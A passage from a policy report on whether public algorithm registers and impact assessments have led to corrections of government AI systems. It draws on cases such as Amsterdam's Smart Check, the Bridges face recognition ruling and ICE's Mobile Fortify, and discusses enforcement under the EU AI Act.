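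Although overseers told Nieuwenhuizen that registers are not useful, some watchdogs use them as a starting point. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, investigated algorithms at the country's ten largest municipalities. It consulted the national register, other public documents and news reports, and then filed freedom-of-information requests for the impact assessments. All but two of the municipalities missed the legal deadline for a decision. Bits of Freedom also found that most of the algorithms were used to identify people who break rules.

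The investigation shows that a campaigner can use a register entry to work out what to ask for, but may then wait months for the impact assessment that would let her judge the system. Publishing the assessment with the entry would remove that wait and help people who lack a campaign group's patience or experience with information requests.

Other readers, such as Janssen, and Das and Guha, have studied the registers more than the systems listed in them. In *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024), the Dutch transparency group Open State Foundation and its partners proposed a five-star scale for openness about algorithms and argued that agencies see transparency as a risk and wait for one another to take the lead. Such work can improve registers, but it checks the algorithms only indirectly.

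In 2023, two members of the Dutch parliament asked about nationality in a foreign ministry algorithm for visa applications, and about how many high-risk algorithms central government used. The state secretary answered that she had no overview of that yet and that the register would have to provide one. This was useful for parliament to know, but it came from her answer rather than from entries in the register.

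Legislators may need help to scrutinize government algorithms in much depth. myScience's *Parliament must gain control over the use of algorithms* refers to several reports suggesting that Dutch parliamentarians know too little about AI to assess the government's use of it. Parliaments can rely on specialists instead, as the US Congress did when GAO examined the federal inventories.

Evidence that agencies learn from each other's entries is weaker still. Floridi hoped that they would, and the Government Digital Service cites sharing innovation as a reason for the British standard. In his 2025 letter, the Dutch state secretary wrote that the register is aimed primarily at citizens but increasingly plays a role for authorities, regulators and researchers. He gave no figures. Counting how often one agency contacts another about an entry would help to test whether agencies learn from the register.

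In the same letter, the government says it wants to turn its algorithm framework into a standard that independent IT auditors can check. An organisation's leadership would then have to answer to its elected council, or an equivalent body, about the auditor's statement, and the national algorithm regulator could build on that. This would give at least some of the information a definite reader, because a city council that receives such a statement has a reason to read it and a particular person to question. Councillors would still need the auditor to explain what the findings mean for residents, since many probably know no more about algorithms than members of the national parliament do.

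## Whether disclosure has led to challenges or corrections

Someone who finds a fault in a register entry or an impact assessment still has to get the agency to act on it. Registers do not record how often agencies do so, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The questions in each case are how the problem was discovered, whether an entry or assessment existed, who used it, and what changed.

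An agency can correct a document about an algorithm without changing the algorithm. Filling in a blank field does not by itself help someone whom a fraud tool has wrongly flagged. Changing the tool protects future applicants, and reviewing past decisions helps people who have already lost money.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was an algorithm that labelled applications for social assistance as worth investigating or not. Amsterdam hoped it would be less biased than its officials and would subject fewer honest applicants to an investigation. The project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, gives the sequence of events:

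1. At the end of 2021, the project team presented the algorithm, its data and a bias analysis to the Participatieraad, a council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on work and income.
2. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory, and thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities.
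3. The team removed potentially discriminatory variables and carried on.
4. From April to August 2023 the city ran a pilot. The model appeared to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, but the evaluators could not determine whether it discriminated.
5. In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had monitored the project, advised the city to end it. The responsible alderman did so that month, because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination.
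6. The following April, after a technical session that two parties had requested, the city council agreed with him.

This is the clearest example of an assessment leading to a correction. The city had made preventing discrimination a condition, tested the tool in practice and had an alderman willing to end the project when the test was inconclusive. The people running the project might have continued it. The Pulitzer Center reports that Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed promising early results had vindicated the team's approach.

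The participation council's contribution is less clear. The overview calls citizen participation crucial, and the council's advice did change the model. But the city started its pilot a year after the council told it to stop, and ended the project 20 months after that advice. The council probably made discrimination harder to ignore, and the inconclusive bias analysis then gave the alderman a reason to act. The council ceased to exist in 2024.

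The public register does not appear to have played a role in these events. The participation council learned about the algorithm from a presentation, de Zwart from following the project, and city councillors from the evaluation and the technical session. The overview mentions the city's register only as a place to read about the algorithm afterwards.

The national Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, is misleading. It is marked as out of use and was last edited in September 2025, but it still describes the pilot in the present tense. It lists a data protection assessment, with a link, and a human rights assessment, without one. It still contains the claim that the model treats groups more equally than officials do on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city has not added the pilot's results or the reason for stopping. An official in another city looking for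 a fraud tool could easily conclude that Amsterdam's was fair.

Journalists have supplied some of the missing information. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases, including bias against women, remained in the pilot and led the city to scrap the system. The city, however, calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Both accounts could be true if the pilot showed a difference between men and women but involved too few applications to establish that the model caused it.

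### Face recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police began trials of live face recognition in 2017. Cameras on a van or a pole scanned passing faces, and software compared them with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a likely match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. By April 2019, the police had used the system about 50 times and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

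South Wales Police announced the trials on social media, put up notices and handed out cards. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he had been near the cameras twice in Cardiff and that the first time he had seen no sign before he came close to the van. He was not on a watchlist. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he went to court and lost in 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Two of those three grounds concerned assessments.

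The court rejected some of the criticisms of the data protection assessment. The police had explained how the system worked, acknowledged that it could intrude on privacy, and discussed what would make its use lawful. They had concluded that their use met those requirements, but the court held that it did not, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Because the police had overlooked this problem, they had not assessed the risks it created for people's rights or planned measures to address those risks.

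An assessment can therefore be fairly detailed and still fail because it starts from a wrong premise. The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, took part in the case and argued that the police had paid too little attention in this assessment to the indiscriminate collection of biometric data. She did not need a register to intervene, but she would have had little to analyse if the police had not written an assessment.

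British public bodies must consider how their policies could affect people of different races and sexes. The only equality assessment the police had completed was an "initial assessment" in April 2017. In court they relied partly on figures compiled by an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts and reported that he saw no bias.

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
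| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

These figures cannot show whether the software was biased, because the police did not know how many men and women had walked past the cameras. Women account for 84 of the 208 false alerts, or about 40 percent. What that means depends on the crowd:

- If 40 percent of the faces were women's, the software was equally likely to flag an innocent man and an innocent woman.
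- If half were women's, it was more likely to flag an innocent man.
- If a quarter were women's, as might happen at a football match, an innocent woman was about twice as likely to be flagged, since (84 / 0.25) / (124 / 0.75) ≈ 2.0.

The police could not check afterwards whether the software was biased, because the system deleted faces that produced no match as a privacy safeguard. The Court of Appeal accepted this but said the software might still have a built-in bias, which needed testing. The supplier said its training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces, but refused to release details. The court found the refusal understandable, but held that the police still had their own duty to check. It also held that having an officer review each match was not a substitute, partly because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

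The court did not find that the software was biased, and it held that the police's use of the software was proportionate. It issued a declaration on the three points Bridges had won, and according to the Court of Appeal's press summary, the police did not seek to appeal. The court also said it hoped that every force planning to use the technology would do everything reasonable to make sure it had no racial or gender bias, which could make the ruling useful well beyond South Wales.

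In Bridges's case against the police, the legal duty to assess seems to have mattered more than publication. The police had made a data protection assessment, so the court could identify what they had missed. If they had made none, their breach would have been easier to prove. A vague paragraph in a register would have given the judges much less to examine, and in most countries no law would have let Bridges ask them to declare it inadequate.

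The route he took is also slow and demanding. More than two and a half years passed between his first encounter with the cameras and the judgment, and he needed an organisation's support. The Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be…* (2026) argues that a ruling against one AI system cannot address systemic problems with the technology. Victoria Collins, an MP who supports the group's call for regulation, says individuals should not bear the burden of identifying and challenging harmful systems. The group's argument understates how much a precedent can help later claimants, but Collins's is hard to dispute.

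### San José's camera pilot

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to evaluate whether object-recognition software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle and periodically drove it through one district. Companies used the pictures to train their software to find potholes, blocked cycle lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles in which people were living.

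The city's digital privacy office expected objections and worked with AIMLab, a team at the research institute Data & Society, on an impact assessment in which community organisations could comment on the pilot. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many residents wanted to know the software's purpose and feared that the city would use it to punish homeless people instead of finding them housing. During the assessment, The Guardian published a front-page article about the pilot that raised many of the same concerns. After an angry public reaction, the city dropped the search for tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety.

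Young and Kneese mostly credit the newspaper's article for the city's response. This is persuasive because they ran the assessment and had reason to claim the credit themselves. But the assessment helped to determine how the city changed the project. Road safety had emerged as a priority for residents during the assessment, so when the city had to narrow the project, it knew of an alternative that people wanted.

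The city might have dropped the search for tents anyway, since it had commissioned the assessment to help set the pilot's scope before wider use. The article came out too early for anyone to know. City officials told Young and Kneese that a public assessment, or one posted earlier, could have addressed some of the concerns in the article. Young and Kneese recommend that future assessors publish early findings, report directly to senior decision-makers and consider working with journalists. They acknowledge that working with journalists can damage the close partnership with developers that gives assessors access.

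### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, the app that American immigration agents use to identify people by their faces, is the best test of a register among these cases. The app is in the inventory and plainly consequential, and many people have tried to restrict it. The order of events matters:

- **20 May 2025:** ICE starts using the app.
- **July 2025:** The Department of Homeland Security publishes an updated inventory without it.
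- **11 September 2025:** Nine senators write to the head of ICE and urge the agency to end its use, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.
- **November 2025:** A coalition of groups objects, in a letter available from EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, that agents treat a match as definitive proof of immigration status. The department's last known policy did not allow face recognition to be the sole basis for enforcement.
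- **28 January 2026:** The app appears in the inventory, eight months after agents started using it.

The public learned of the app from the news site 404 Media, as FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) notes, rather than from the inventory. The inventory had no entry for the app when the senators and the coalition made their main demands.

Homeland Security's inventory entry from January added official admissions to what reporters had found. The department gave the app's start date and named NEC as the supplier of the matching technology. It classed the app as high-impact and marked all eight safeguards as in progress, including the testing that agencies are supposed to do before deployment. ICE also disclosed that it had not tested or evaluated the app's AI models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department. The answer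 about training for agents refers to monitoring protocols and was probably copied from the field above.

Critics soon used this material. In February Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, cited the inventory in a guide to the app, along with news reports and a court complaint from the Illinois attorney general dated 12 January, which predates the inventory entry. In September Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) linked to the entry in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, an article that draws on a submission to a United Nations expert on racism. Three campaign groups published a report that describes the app as high-impact and counts the department's other face recognition tools. According to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*, the groups found that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, and that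 people it misidentifies may have no clear way to challenge the result.

This shows that people read the entries and can use them to strengthen their case. But the department has not ended the app or strictly limited it, as these critics want. By the summer, the department had replaced "in progress" in the monitoring field with a statement that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the department gave no monitoring results or accuracy rate. The department still listed the app as deployed. It may have changed its answer because the April 2026 deadline for safeguards had passed in the meantime, not because of the critics.

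The official check of the inventory could not have forced a correction. EconoTimes reports that in February GAO found that the inventory contained the required information. An entry with "in progress" in every safeguard field can pass such a check, because "in progress" is a permitted answer. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and ICE have not met even the minimal standards the administration set. Their conclusion can differ from GAO's because GAO checked whether the department had supplied the required items, while they asked whether the public could use the answers to assess the risks.

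The inventory also led to criticism of how the department classified ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants. The department set aside the presumption that the tool is high-impact, saying that it only produces addresses in a standard format and is not a principal basis for decisions. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the department's reliance on human review to avoid stricter classification rests on a fallacy. Without the inventory, she would have had no official classification to dispute. The department had not changed the classification by October.

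Public attention can at least prompt a fuller explanation. When DHS (2024) published its 2024 inventory, it highlighted its risk management for two immigration enforcement uses in which it had seen "significant public interest".

### An audit that started from an inventory

Auditors, unlike campaigners, can use an inventory to ask to see the systems it lists. GAO reviewed how the Department of Homeland Security manages AI for cybersecurity, and found two such uses listed in the department's public inventory. One was not AI, and the department had no process for checking whether entries were correctly labelled. For the other, the department had not ensured that the data used to develop the system was reliable. GAO recommended that it fix both problems.

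This is a small example of what supporters of registers hope for. GAO, an outsider, consulted the list, examined a system on it and found a weakness that was not apparent from the entry. It could do this because it has the right to request documents and the staff to assess them. A journalist could not have learned much about the quality of the data from the same two entries. However, GAO's recommendation is not yet a correction, and it concerned a tool for protecting computers rather than one that decides whether someone may stay in the country.

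Auditors can also find what an inventory omits. EconoTimes reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found, in an audit, that the department had omitted 66 uses of AI from its public inventory without a formal justification, although they were on its internal list.

### Tools that ended without an explanation

It is hard to tell what caused a correction, as with two ICE tools that the department retired in 2026. One of them, the Hurricane Score, had been used since February 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond, on a scale of one to five. It had appeared in several inventories, campaigners had criticised the department's AI for years, and a deadline for new safeguards had just passed. Any of these could explain the retirement. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings suggested to FedScoop another reason, that the score probably did not help ICE as intended.

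The other was a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. FedScoop noted in January that NBC News had reported an error in an AI screening tool that sent ICE recruits to offices without training, but it was unclear whether this was the same tool. The inventory entry appeared that month, and ICE had retired the tool by July. The news coverage, disclosure and retirement may be connected, since they came within about six months, but an agency would have good reason to drop a tool that sent untrained recruits into the field even if no outsider heard of the problem.

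### Cases that began without a register

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from different databases to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that the government used it from 2014 despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State (the government's legal adviser), and without a transparent process for citizens. Activists took the government to court, and in February 2020 the Hague District Court held that SyRI violated the right to private and family life. The court also noted a risk that the system would create links based on bias, such as against people with an immigration background. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories*, the law behind SyRI was struck down and the system stopped.

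In this case, two official bodies had read the government's plans and objected, giving it the kind of warning a good impact assessment would provide. The government went ahead because it was free to disregard them, and six years passed before a court could make it stop. Better disclosure might have brought the case to court sooner, but a ruling would still have been needed to stop the government.

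Palantir's policing platform in New Orleans, the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot and DUO's student-grant algorithm also became public without a register entry. DUO treats its algorithm as exempt from the Dutch register.

| Case | How the problem came to light | Entry or assessment | Who used it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Advisory council, then the city's own pilot | Both | City officials used the assessments; no known use of the entry | City removed variables, then dropped the tool |
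| Face recognition, South Wales | Police announced it; a campaigner sued | Two assessments | Claimant, regulator and court | Court declared the use unlawful on three grounds |
| Camera pilot, San José | Newspaper, during the assessment | Unfinished assessment | Residents and city staff | City dropped the search for tents and lived-in vehicles |
| Mobile Fortify, United States | News site | Entry eight months after deployment | Campaigners and journalists | Department updated the entry; app still in use |
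| Cybersecurity AI, Homeland Security | Audit | Entry | GAO | GAO recommended better checks of labels and data |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Objections from official bodies; activists sued | No register yet | Nobody | Court struck down the law; system stopped |
| Policing platform, New Orleans | The arrangement became public | Neither | Nobody | Mayor's office did not renew it |
| Loan fraud pilot, Small Business Administration | Inspector general | Missing from the inventory | Nobody | Agency agreed to create a process for identifying high-impact uses |

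Only GAO's audit started from a register, and it did not concern harm to the public. In the other cases, reporters, campaigners, advisers or inspectors raised the concerns. When a register entry or assessment mattered, it was mostly as evidence for people who were already investigating. Impact assessments have had more effect than register entries. In Amsterdam, South Wales and San José, an assessment contributed to a decision about the system, whereas the Mobile Fortify entry has so far led only to more writing about the app. The accounts of these cases mention no agency that reviewed decisions it had already made with a tool.

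### Why the cases could mislead

Three of these failures came before the disclosures that might have exposed them, so the table does not show that registers cause almost no corrections. The court ended SyRI before the first Dutch city register opened in September 2020, and the childcare benefits scandal also came before that register. Australia's Robodebt scheme came before the country's transparency statements. These cases show that outsiders can uncover a system without a register, but they are not evidence that a register would have failed.

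The fairest tests are systems that belonged in a register and harmed people while it was open. Mobile Fortify and the loan fraud pilot qualify, but the agencies listed them late or not at all. DUO's algorithm would also qualify if not for the exemption. All three are failures of coverage, so they show little about what would have happened if the agency had published a good entry on the first day.

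Corrections prompted by registers may also be undercounted. Newspapers report the scandals they uncover, but if an auditor asks about a register entry and an official quietly fixes the tool, there may be no article, lawsuit or press release. Suppose that registers prompt 20 corrections a year and newspapers prompt five. If outsiders hear about one in 20 of the register corrections and all of the newspaper ones, they will count one from registers and five from newspapers, although registers prompted four times as many.

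Corrections before launch are even harder to see. If a team starts the questionnaire, realises that it cannot justify its fraud tool and abandons the project, there is nothing to register. Smart Check is known mainly because Amsterdam involved so many people and journalists then reconstructed the project. The Dutch health inspectorate's case is more typical. It dropped a risk model before registering it. Officials may have noticed a fault while describing the model, or they may have stopped for an unrelated reason.

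Giving impact assessments all the credit for Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check could also exaggerate what they can do elsewhere. The city assessed the system thoroughly, but a city that pays for a bias analysis, a pilot and an outside expert probably also has officials who are willing to stop. An agency that does not care about bias could complete the same forms and carry on.

These biases could hide a considerable effect of registers on minor faults, but they are less likely to hide a large effect on serious ones. A campaigner who stopped a harmful system with information from a register would have good reason to publicise it, and governments that want to defend their registers would repeat the story. No such story appears among these cases, which is some evidence that registers rarely help people stop harmful systems.

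### What would show that a register made a difference

To show that a register entry led to a correction in a particular case, one would need evidence that a reader learned something from the entry that she could not easily have learned elsewhere, that she used it in a challenge, and that the agency changed the system because of that challenge. The first two are reasonably well documented for Mobile Fortify, since its entry disclosed that safeguards were unfinished and critics cited this. There is no evidence that the agency changed the system because of the criticism.

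Agencies could make such accounts much easier to write by adding a register field for what prompted each change to a system, with options such as an internal test, a complaint, an audit, an information request, a court case, press coverage or a supplier's update. A separate list could give a one-sentence reason for each project that an agency abandoned after an assessment. Some agencies would choose the most flattering explanation, and a project often ends for several reasons, but even imperfect answers would show whether anyone ever credits the register. For Smart Check, Amsterdam would only need to copy the alderman's reason into the entry.

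A government with a backlog of systems to register could get stronger evidence by registering them in random order and comparing those registered early with those still waiting. Suppose that 5 percent of unregistered systems change each year because of an outside challenge, and that registration doubles this to 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 systems in each group. Dutch ministries had only 90 impactful algorithms left to register at the end of 2025, too few to run this experiment alone.

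Testing the effect on individual decisions is easier, because agencies make so many of them. A benefits office could add a link to the relevant register entry to a random half of its refusal letters. If 2 percent of people normally object, and the link raises this to 3 percent, the office would need about 3,800 letters in each group:

7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800

With that many letters, the office would expect about 76 objections from people without the link and 114 from people with it. It should then count how many succeed in each group. If 20 succeeded without the link and 30 with it, the link would have helped about ten people recover a benefit the office had wrongly refused. If 20 succeeded in each group, the link would only have led to more failed objections. The office could also record the grounds of each objection, because several successful ones about the same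 error would suggest a fault in the tool itself.

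## What the law can do when an agency fails to comply

Suppose several claimants object to the same error in a fraud tool and the benefits office ignores them, or suppose it never registered the tool at all. What happens next depends on the legal force of the duty it neglected. The possible consequences, roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

1. nothing;
2. a reminder from the ministry that runs the scheme;
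3. a critical report from an auditor, an inspector or a parliamentary committee;
4. loss of permission to use the system;
5. a fine;
6. a court order.

The order of the top sanctions is debatable. Public bodies pay fines with public money, so officials may fear having to switch a tool off more than they fear a fine. Losing permission to use a tool also has little effect if the agency itself decides whether it has lost that permission.

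### The legal force of each scheme

| Scheme | Legal basis | Strongest likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| British ATRS | Government policy | Critical report |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Agreements between ministries | Critical report |
| Australian transparency statements | Government policy | Critical report |
| Canadian impact assessment | Treasury Board directive | Measures imposed by the Treasury Board |
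| American inventory | Statute of 2022 | Critical report, possibly a court order to publish |
| American safeguards for high-impact AI | OMB memorandum | Loss of permission, decided by the agency |
| EU register and rights assessment | EU regulation | Loss of permission, and fines where national law allows them |

The British standard is mandatory only because the government has told its departments to use it. The 2024 scope policy is not a statute and gives no regulator the power to penalise a missing record. Criticism may have some effect. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that departments had published only 33 records by January. A year later there were 125, although the government was also working towards its own deadline. British courts sometimes hold public bodies to their published policies, so a claimant could try to enforce the standard. A claim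 based on equality or data protection law would be stronger, as the Bridges ruling showed.

No statute requires Dutch agencies to use the national register either, but Dutch courts have established a duty to disclose. In 2017 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled on AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on nature reserves. It held that the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind such calculations without waiting for a request, so that people can challenge the resulting decisions. An agency that leaves its register entry blank may therefore lose a case about a permit, even if it faces no penalty for the blank entry.

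Australia's policy on responsible AI use requires transparency statements, and its second version, from December 2025, added impact assessments for some uses, but it provides no fines. Canada's directive has more authority because the Treasury Board issues it under the Financial Administration Act and can take any measure the act allows against a department that breaks it. These measures are internal to government. An applicant who is refused can ask a court to review the refusal and could cite a missing assessment as evidence of unfairness, but the directive does not give her a right to have the assessment done.

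The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, is the statutory basis for the American inventory. It directs OMB to require inventories for five years, so the statutory duty ends in early 2028 unless Congress extends it. The act has no penalties, but a court could perhaps order an agency to publish a missing inventory. In July 2025, for example, a federal judge ordered OMB to restore a website of spending decisions that another statute required it to maintain. A case about a vague entry would be much harder to win, because agencies only have to publish inventories "to the extent practicable" and in a manner that OMB determines.

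OMB's memorandum M-25-21 sets the safeguards for high-impact AI, and a later administration can withdraw it. An agency must stop using any tool that does not meet the safeguards, but the agency itself decides whether a tool meets them, as the relabelling around the April 2026 deadline showed.

### Who must register and assess under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is the only scheme in the table that combines a statutory duty to register, a ban on using unregistered systems, and possible fines. It applies mainly to systems in eight high-risk areas listed in its Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections.

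The European Commission's *Article 49* normally requires two registrations. The provider (the company or body that developed the system) registers it before putting it on the market. A public authority that wants to use the system then registers its own use. Because the register lists systems and their uses separately, a reader could see which authorities use the same system.

The duty to assess covers a somewhat different group. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance.

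| Who uses the system | Registers its use? | Assesses effects on rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Public authority, in most high-risk areas | Yes, publicly | Yes |
| Police, migration or border authority, for its core work | Yes, in a non-public section | Yes |
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The system is registered nationally | No |
| Private provider of a public service | Only if it acts for a public authority | Yes |
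| Bank or insurer, for credit scores or life and health insurance | No | Yes |

The assessment must describe:

- how the organisation will use the system in its own processes;
- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

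For the benefits office, this would mean naming honest claimants as an affected group and delayed payments as a harm. The office would send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The office does not have to wait for approval before using the tool. It must update the assessment if something in it changes, but in similar cases it may reuse an earlier one, including the provider's. Reuse saves work but could repeat the problem with the Canadian pay assistant, where the people who wanted the tool described its effects.

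A fraud tool that scores individual claimants would probably be high-risk, because the Act covers AI that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory tasks for a human decision, but the provider could not easily rely on this exemption because it excludes systems that profile people. This rule is stricter than the American "principal basis" test. But the Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, so it would generally not cover a program that applies fixed rules written by people, as Robodebt did.

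### What the public will be able to read

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires most of the database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. Under the Commission's *Annex VIII*, the provider's entry must describe the system's purpose, the data it uses and its operating logic, and include the instructions for use. The public authority's entry must include its contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection assessments. Both must keep their entries up to date.

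The form has no field for the system's error rate in use or for how often staff overrule it. An authority could include both in its summary but doesn't have to. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the Act for requiring a filed summary instead of "a full adversarial rights test", in which someone would argue against the authority's account. Canada, by comparison, publishes the answers to its whole questionnaire.

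Police, migration and border authorities register in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Entries there are shorter than public ones because the provider leaves out the description of the data and operating logic, and the authority leaves out both summaries. The regulator should still receive the rights assessment directly, but journalists and campaigners have no equivalent way to get it. If a European immigration authority used an app like Mobile Fortify, critics would not have the kind of entry that American campaigners quoted.

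Withholding information field by field, as Britain does, would protect the same secrets and still let the public see that a border system exists, who supplies it and how to complain.

*Governing AI Through Assessment* (Masai, Carta and Arnaldi, 2025) describes the Act's approach as "enforced self-regulation", since the law obliges organisations to set up internal controls. It notes that the European Parliament had wanted deployers to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, including equality bodies and consumer agencies, but the final Act dropped this requirement. A deployer can also accept a high risk in its assessment if the expected benefits justify it, so the benefits office could record that most people it flags are honest and still go ahead.

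Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, fear a "tick box culture". They want affected people and outside experts to take part, a public record of what they said, and a real possibility that an organisation will decide against using a system. They also want a way to challenge an assessment and to hold an organisation to the promises in it. Enforcing those promises seems especially useful. If the benefits office promised that staff would check every flag but then approved flags automatically, a claimant could complain about a specific broken promise.

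### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act before most of these duties took effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

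The duties for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The December date matters more for public registers because the registration and rights assessment duties concern Annex III systems.

The Omnibus delayed three sections of the Act, covering which systems are high-risk, what requirements they must meet, and what providers and deployers must do. Article 49, which requires registration, is in a different section, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But an authority only has to register a "high-risk" system, and the rules that define the term do not yet apply. This probably means that nobody has to register before December 2027, though the Omnibus could have made this explicit.

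An authority that starts using a system before 2 December 2027 has until 2 August 2030 to comply, provided the system's design does not change significantly. The 2030 deadline was in the original Act, but the delay extends it to systems introduced during another 16 months. A benefits office that launches a fraud tool in November 2027 could run it for 32 months after the rules begin without registering or assessing it under the Act.

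The grace period also depends on when the first unit of a model went on the market, so a city could apparently buy a product in 2029 that was launched in 2027 and unchanged since, and still rely on the later deadline. This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and to avoid redesigns, including those that would make a tool fairer.

The other dispute was about systems that fall within a high-risk area but that the provider considers harmless enough to exempt. The original Act required providers to register these too, but the European Commission proposed ending that requirement. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the EU's data protection bodies advised against the change, arguing that it would undermine accountability and public trust. According to another firm, A&O Shearman, both the Council and the Parliament put the requirement back during negotiations.

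They kept the registration but removed two fields from the form: a short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, and a list of the countries where it is available. Providers must still state which legal condition for exemption they rely on. They must also document their reasoning, and national authorities can ask for it, but the public will see only the condition.

This saves very little work, since the provider has to write the reasoning down anyway. It also removes what outsiders most need to dispute an exemption. The Justice Department repeated the same sentence in the American inventory, which at least let readers see that it had not explained its decisions. Public authorities also do not have to register their use of exempted systems, so a reader may learn that an exempted tool for sorting benefit applications exists, but not which country or office uses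 it.

An organisation can now include parts of its data protection assessment in the rights assessment, or refer to them, which should reduce duplication. But the data protection assessment may be unpublished, so a cross-reference could leave the public with a summary of a document it cannot read. Equality bodies and similar authorities will now obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay, but they keep any powers under other laws to ask an agency directly.

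### Bans and fines

If a public authority finds that a high-risk system it plans to use is not in the database, the European Commission's *Article 26* bars it from using the system and requires it to inform the supplier. This is a good sanction for a missing entry because anyone can check whether the entry exists and the supplier has a commercial reason to add it. It does not help much with a bad entry, since a vague description still counts as registration.

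The same article requires authorities to register their own use, and to inform people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them. With that notice, people could know which register entry to look for, especially if authorities include a link. Law enforcement follows separate rules on notice.

*Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets fines of up to €15 million for breaking the duties in Article 26. But the list of duties with that maximum omits Article 27, so an authority that registers its tool but skips the rights assessment faces only whatever penalty its own country sets. Each country also decides how far its public bodies can be fined at all, so a benefits office could risk a large fine in one member state and none in another for the same failure.

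Data protection law already allows fines for some failures of this kind, and past cases suggest what to expect. In 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over an unlawful blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fine included €450,000 for waiting more than a year before asking its own privacy officer for advice on the data protection assessment. British practice is milder. In 2024 the regulator reprimanded a school in Essex for introducing face recognition for canteen payments without a data protection assessment.

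The Dutch fine shows that a regulator can penalize an agency for neglecting an assessment. It is less clear that such a fine deters anyone, because the money moves from one part of the state to another and the responsible officials do not pay it. An order to stop using the tool is probably a better deterrent for a public body, and it also protects claimants while the tool is off. If a fraud tool saves an office €200,000 a month, for example, switching it off for six months would cost €1.2 million, and the officials' colleagues would notice its absence every month.

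### When courts can stop a project

Courts have used this sanction in environmental law for more than fifty years. The American statute of 1969 that inspired AI Now's proposal has no provision for lawsuits, but courts soon allowed people to sue under general administrative law. If a court finds that an agency wrongly omitted an environmental statement or wrote an inadequate one, it can cancel the approval and send the matter back to the agency. Work may have to stop until the agency completes a proper assessment.

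British courts have similar powers. In 2000 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, quashed planning permission for the redevelopment of Fulham Football Club's ground because nobody had carried out the required environmental assessment. Officials had much of the relevant information in scattered documents, but the court ruled this insufficient because the public was entitled to an assessment it could read and comment on. A missing algorithmic transparency record has no such consequence in Britain.

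Under the National Environmental Policy Act, American courts can enforce only procedure. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency that honestly describes serious damage may still approve a project. In 2025 the court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an impact statement should cover, and added that even a deficient statement does not always justify cancelling an approval.

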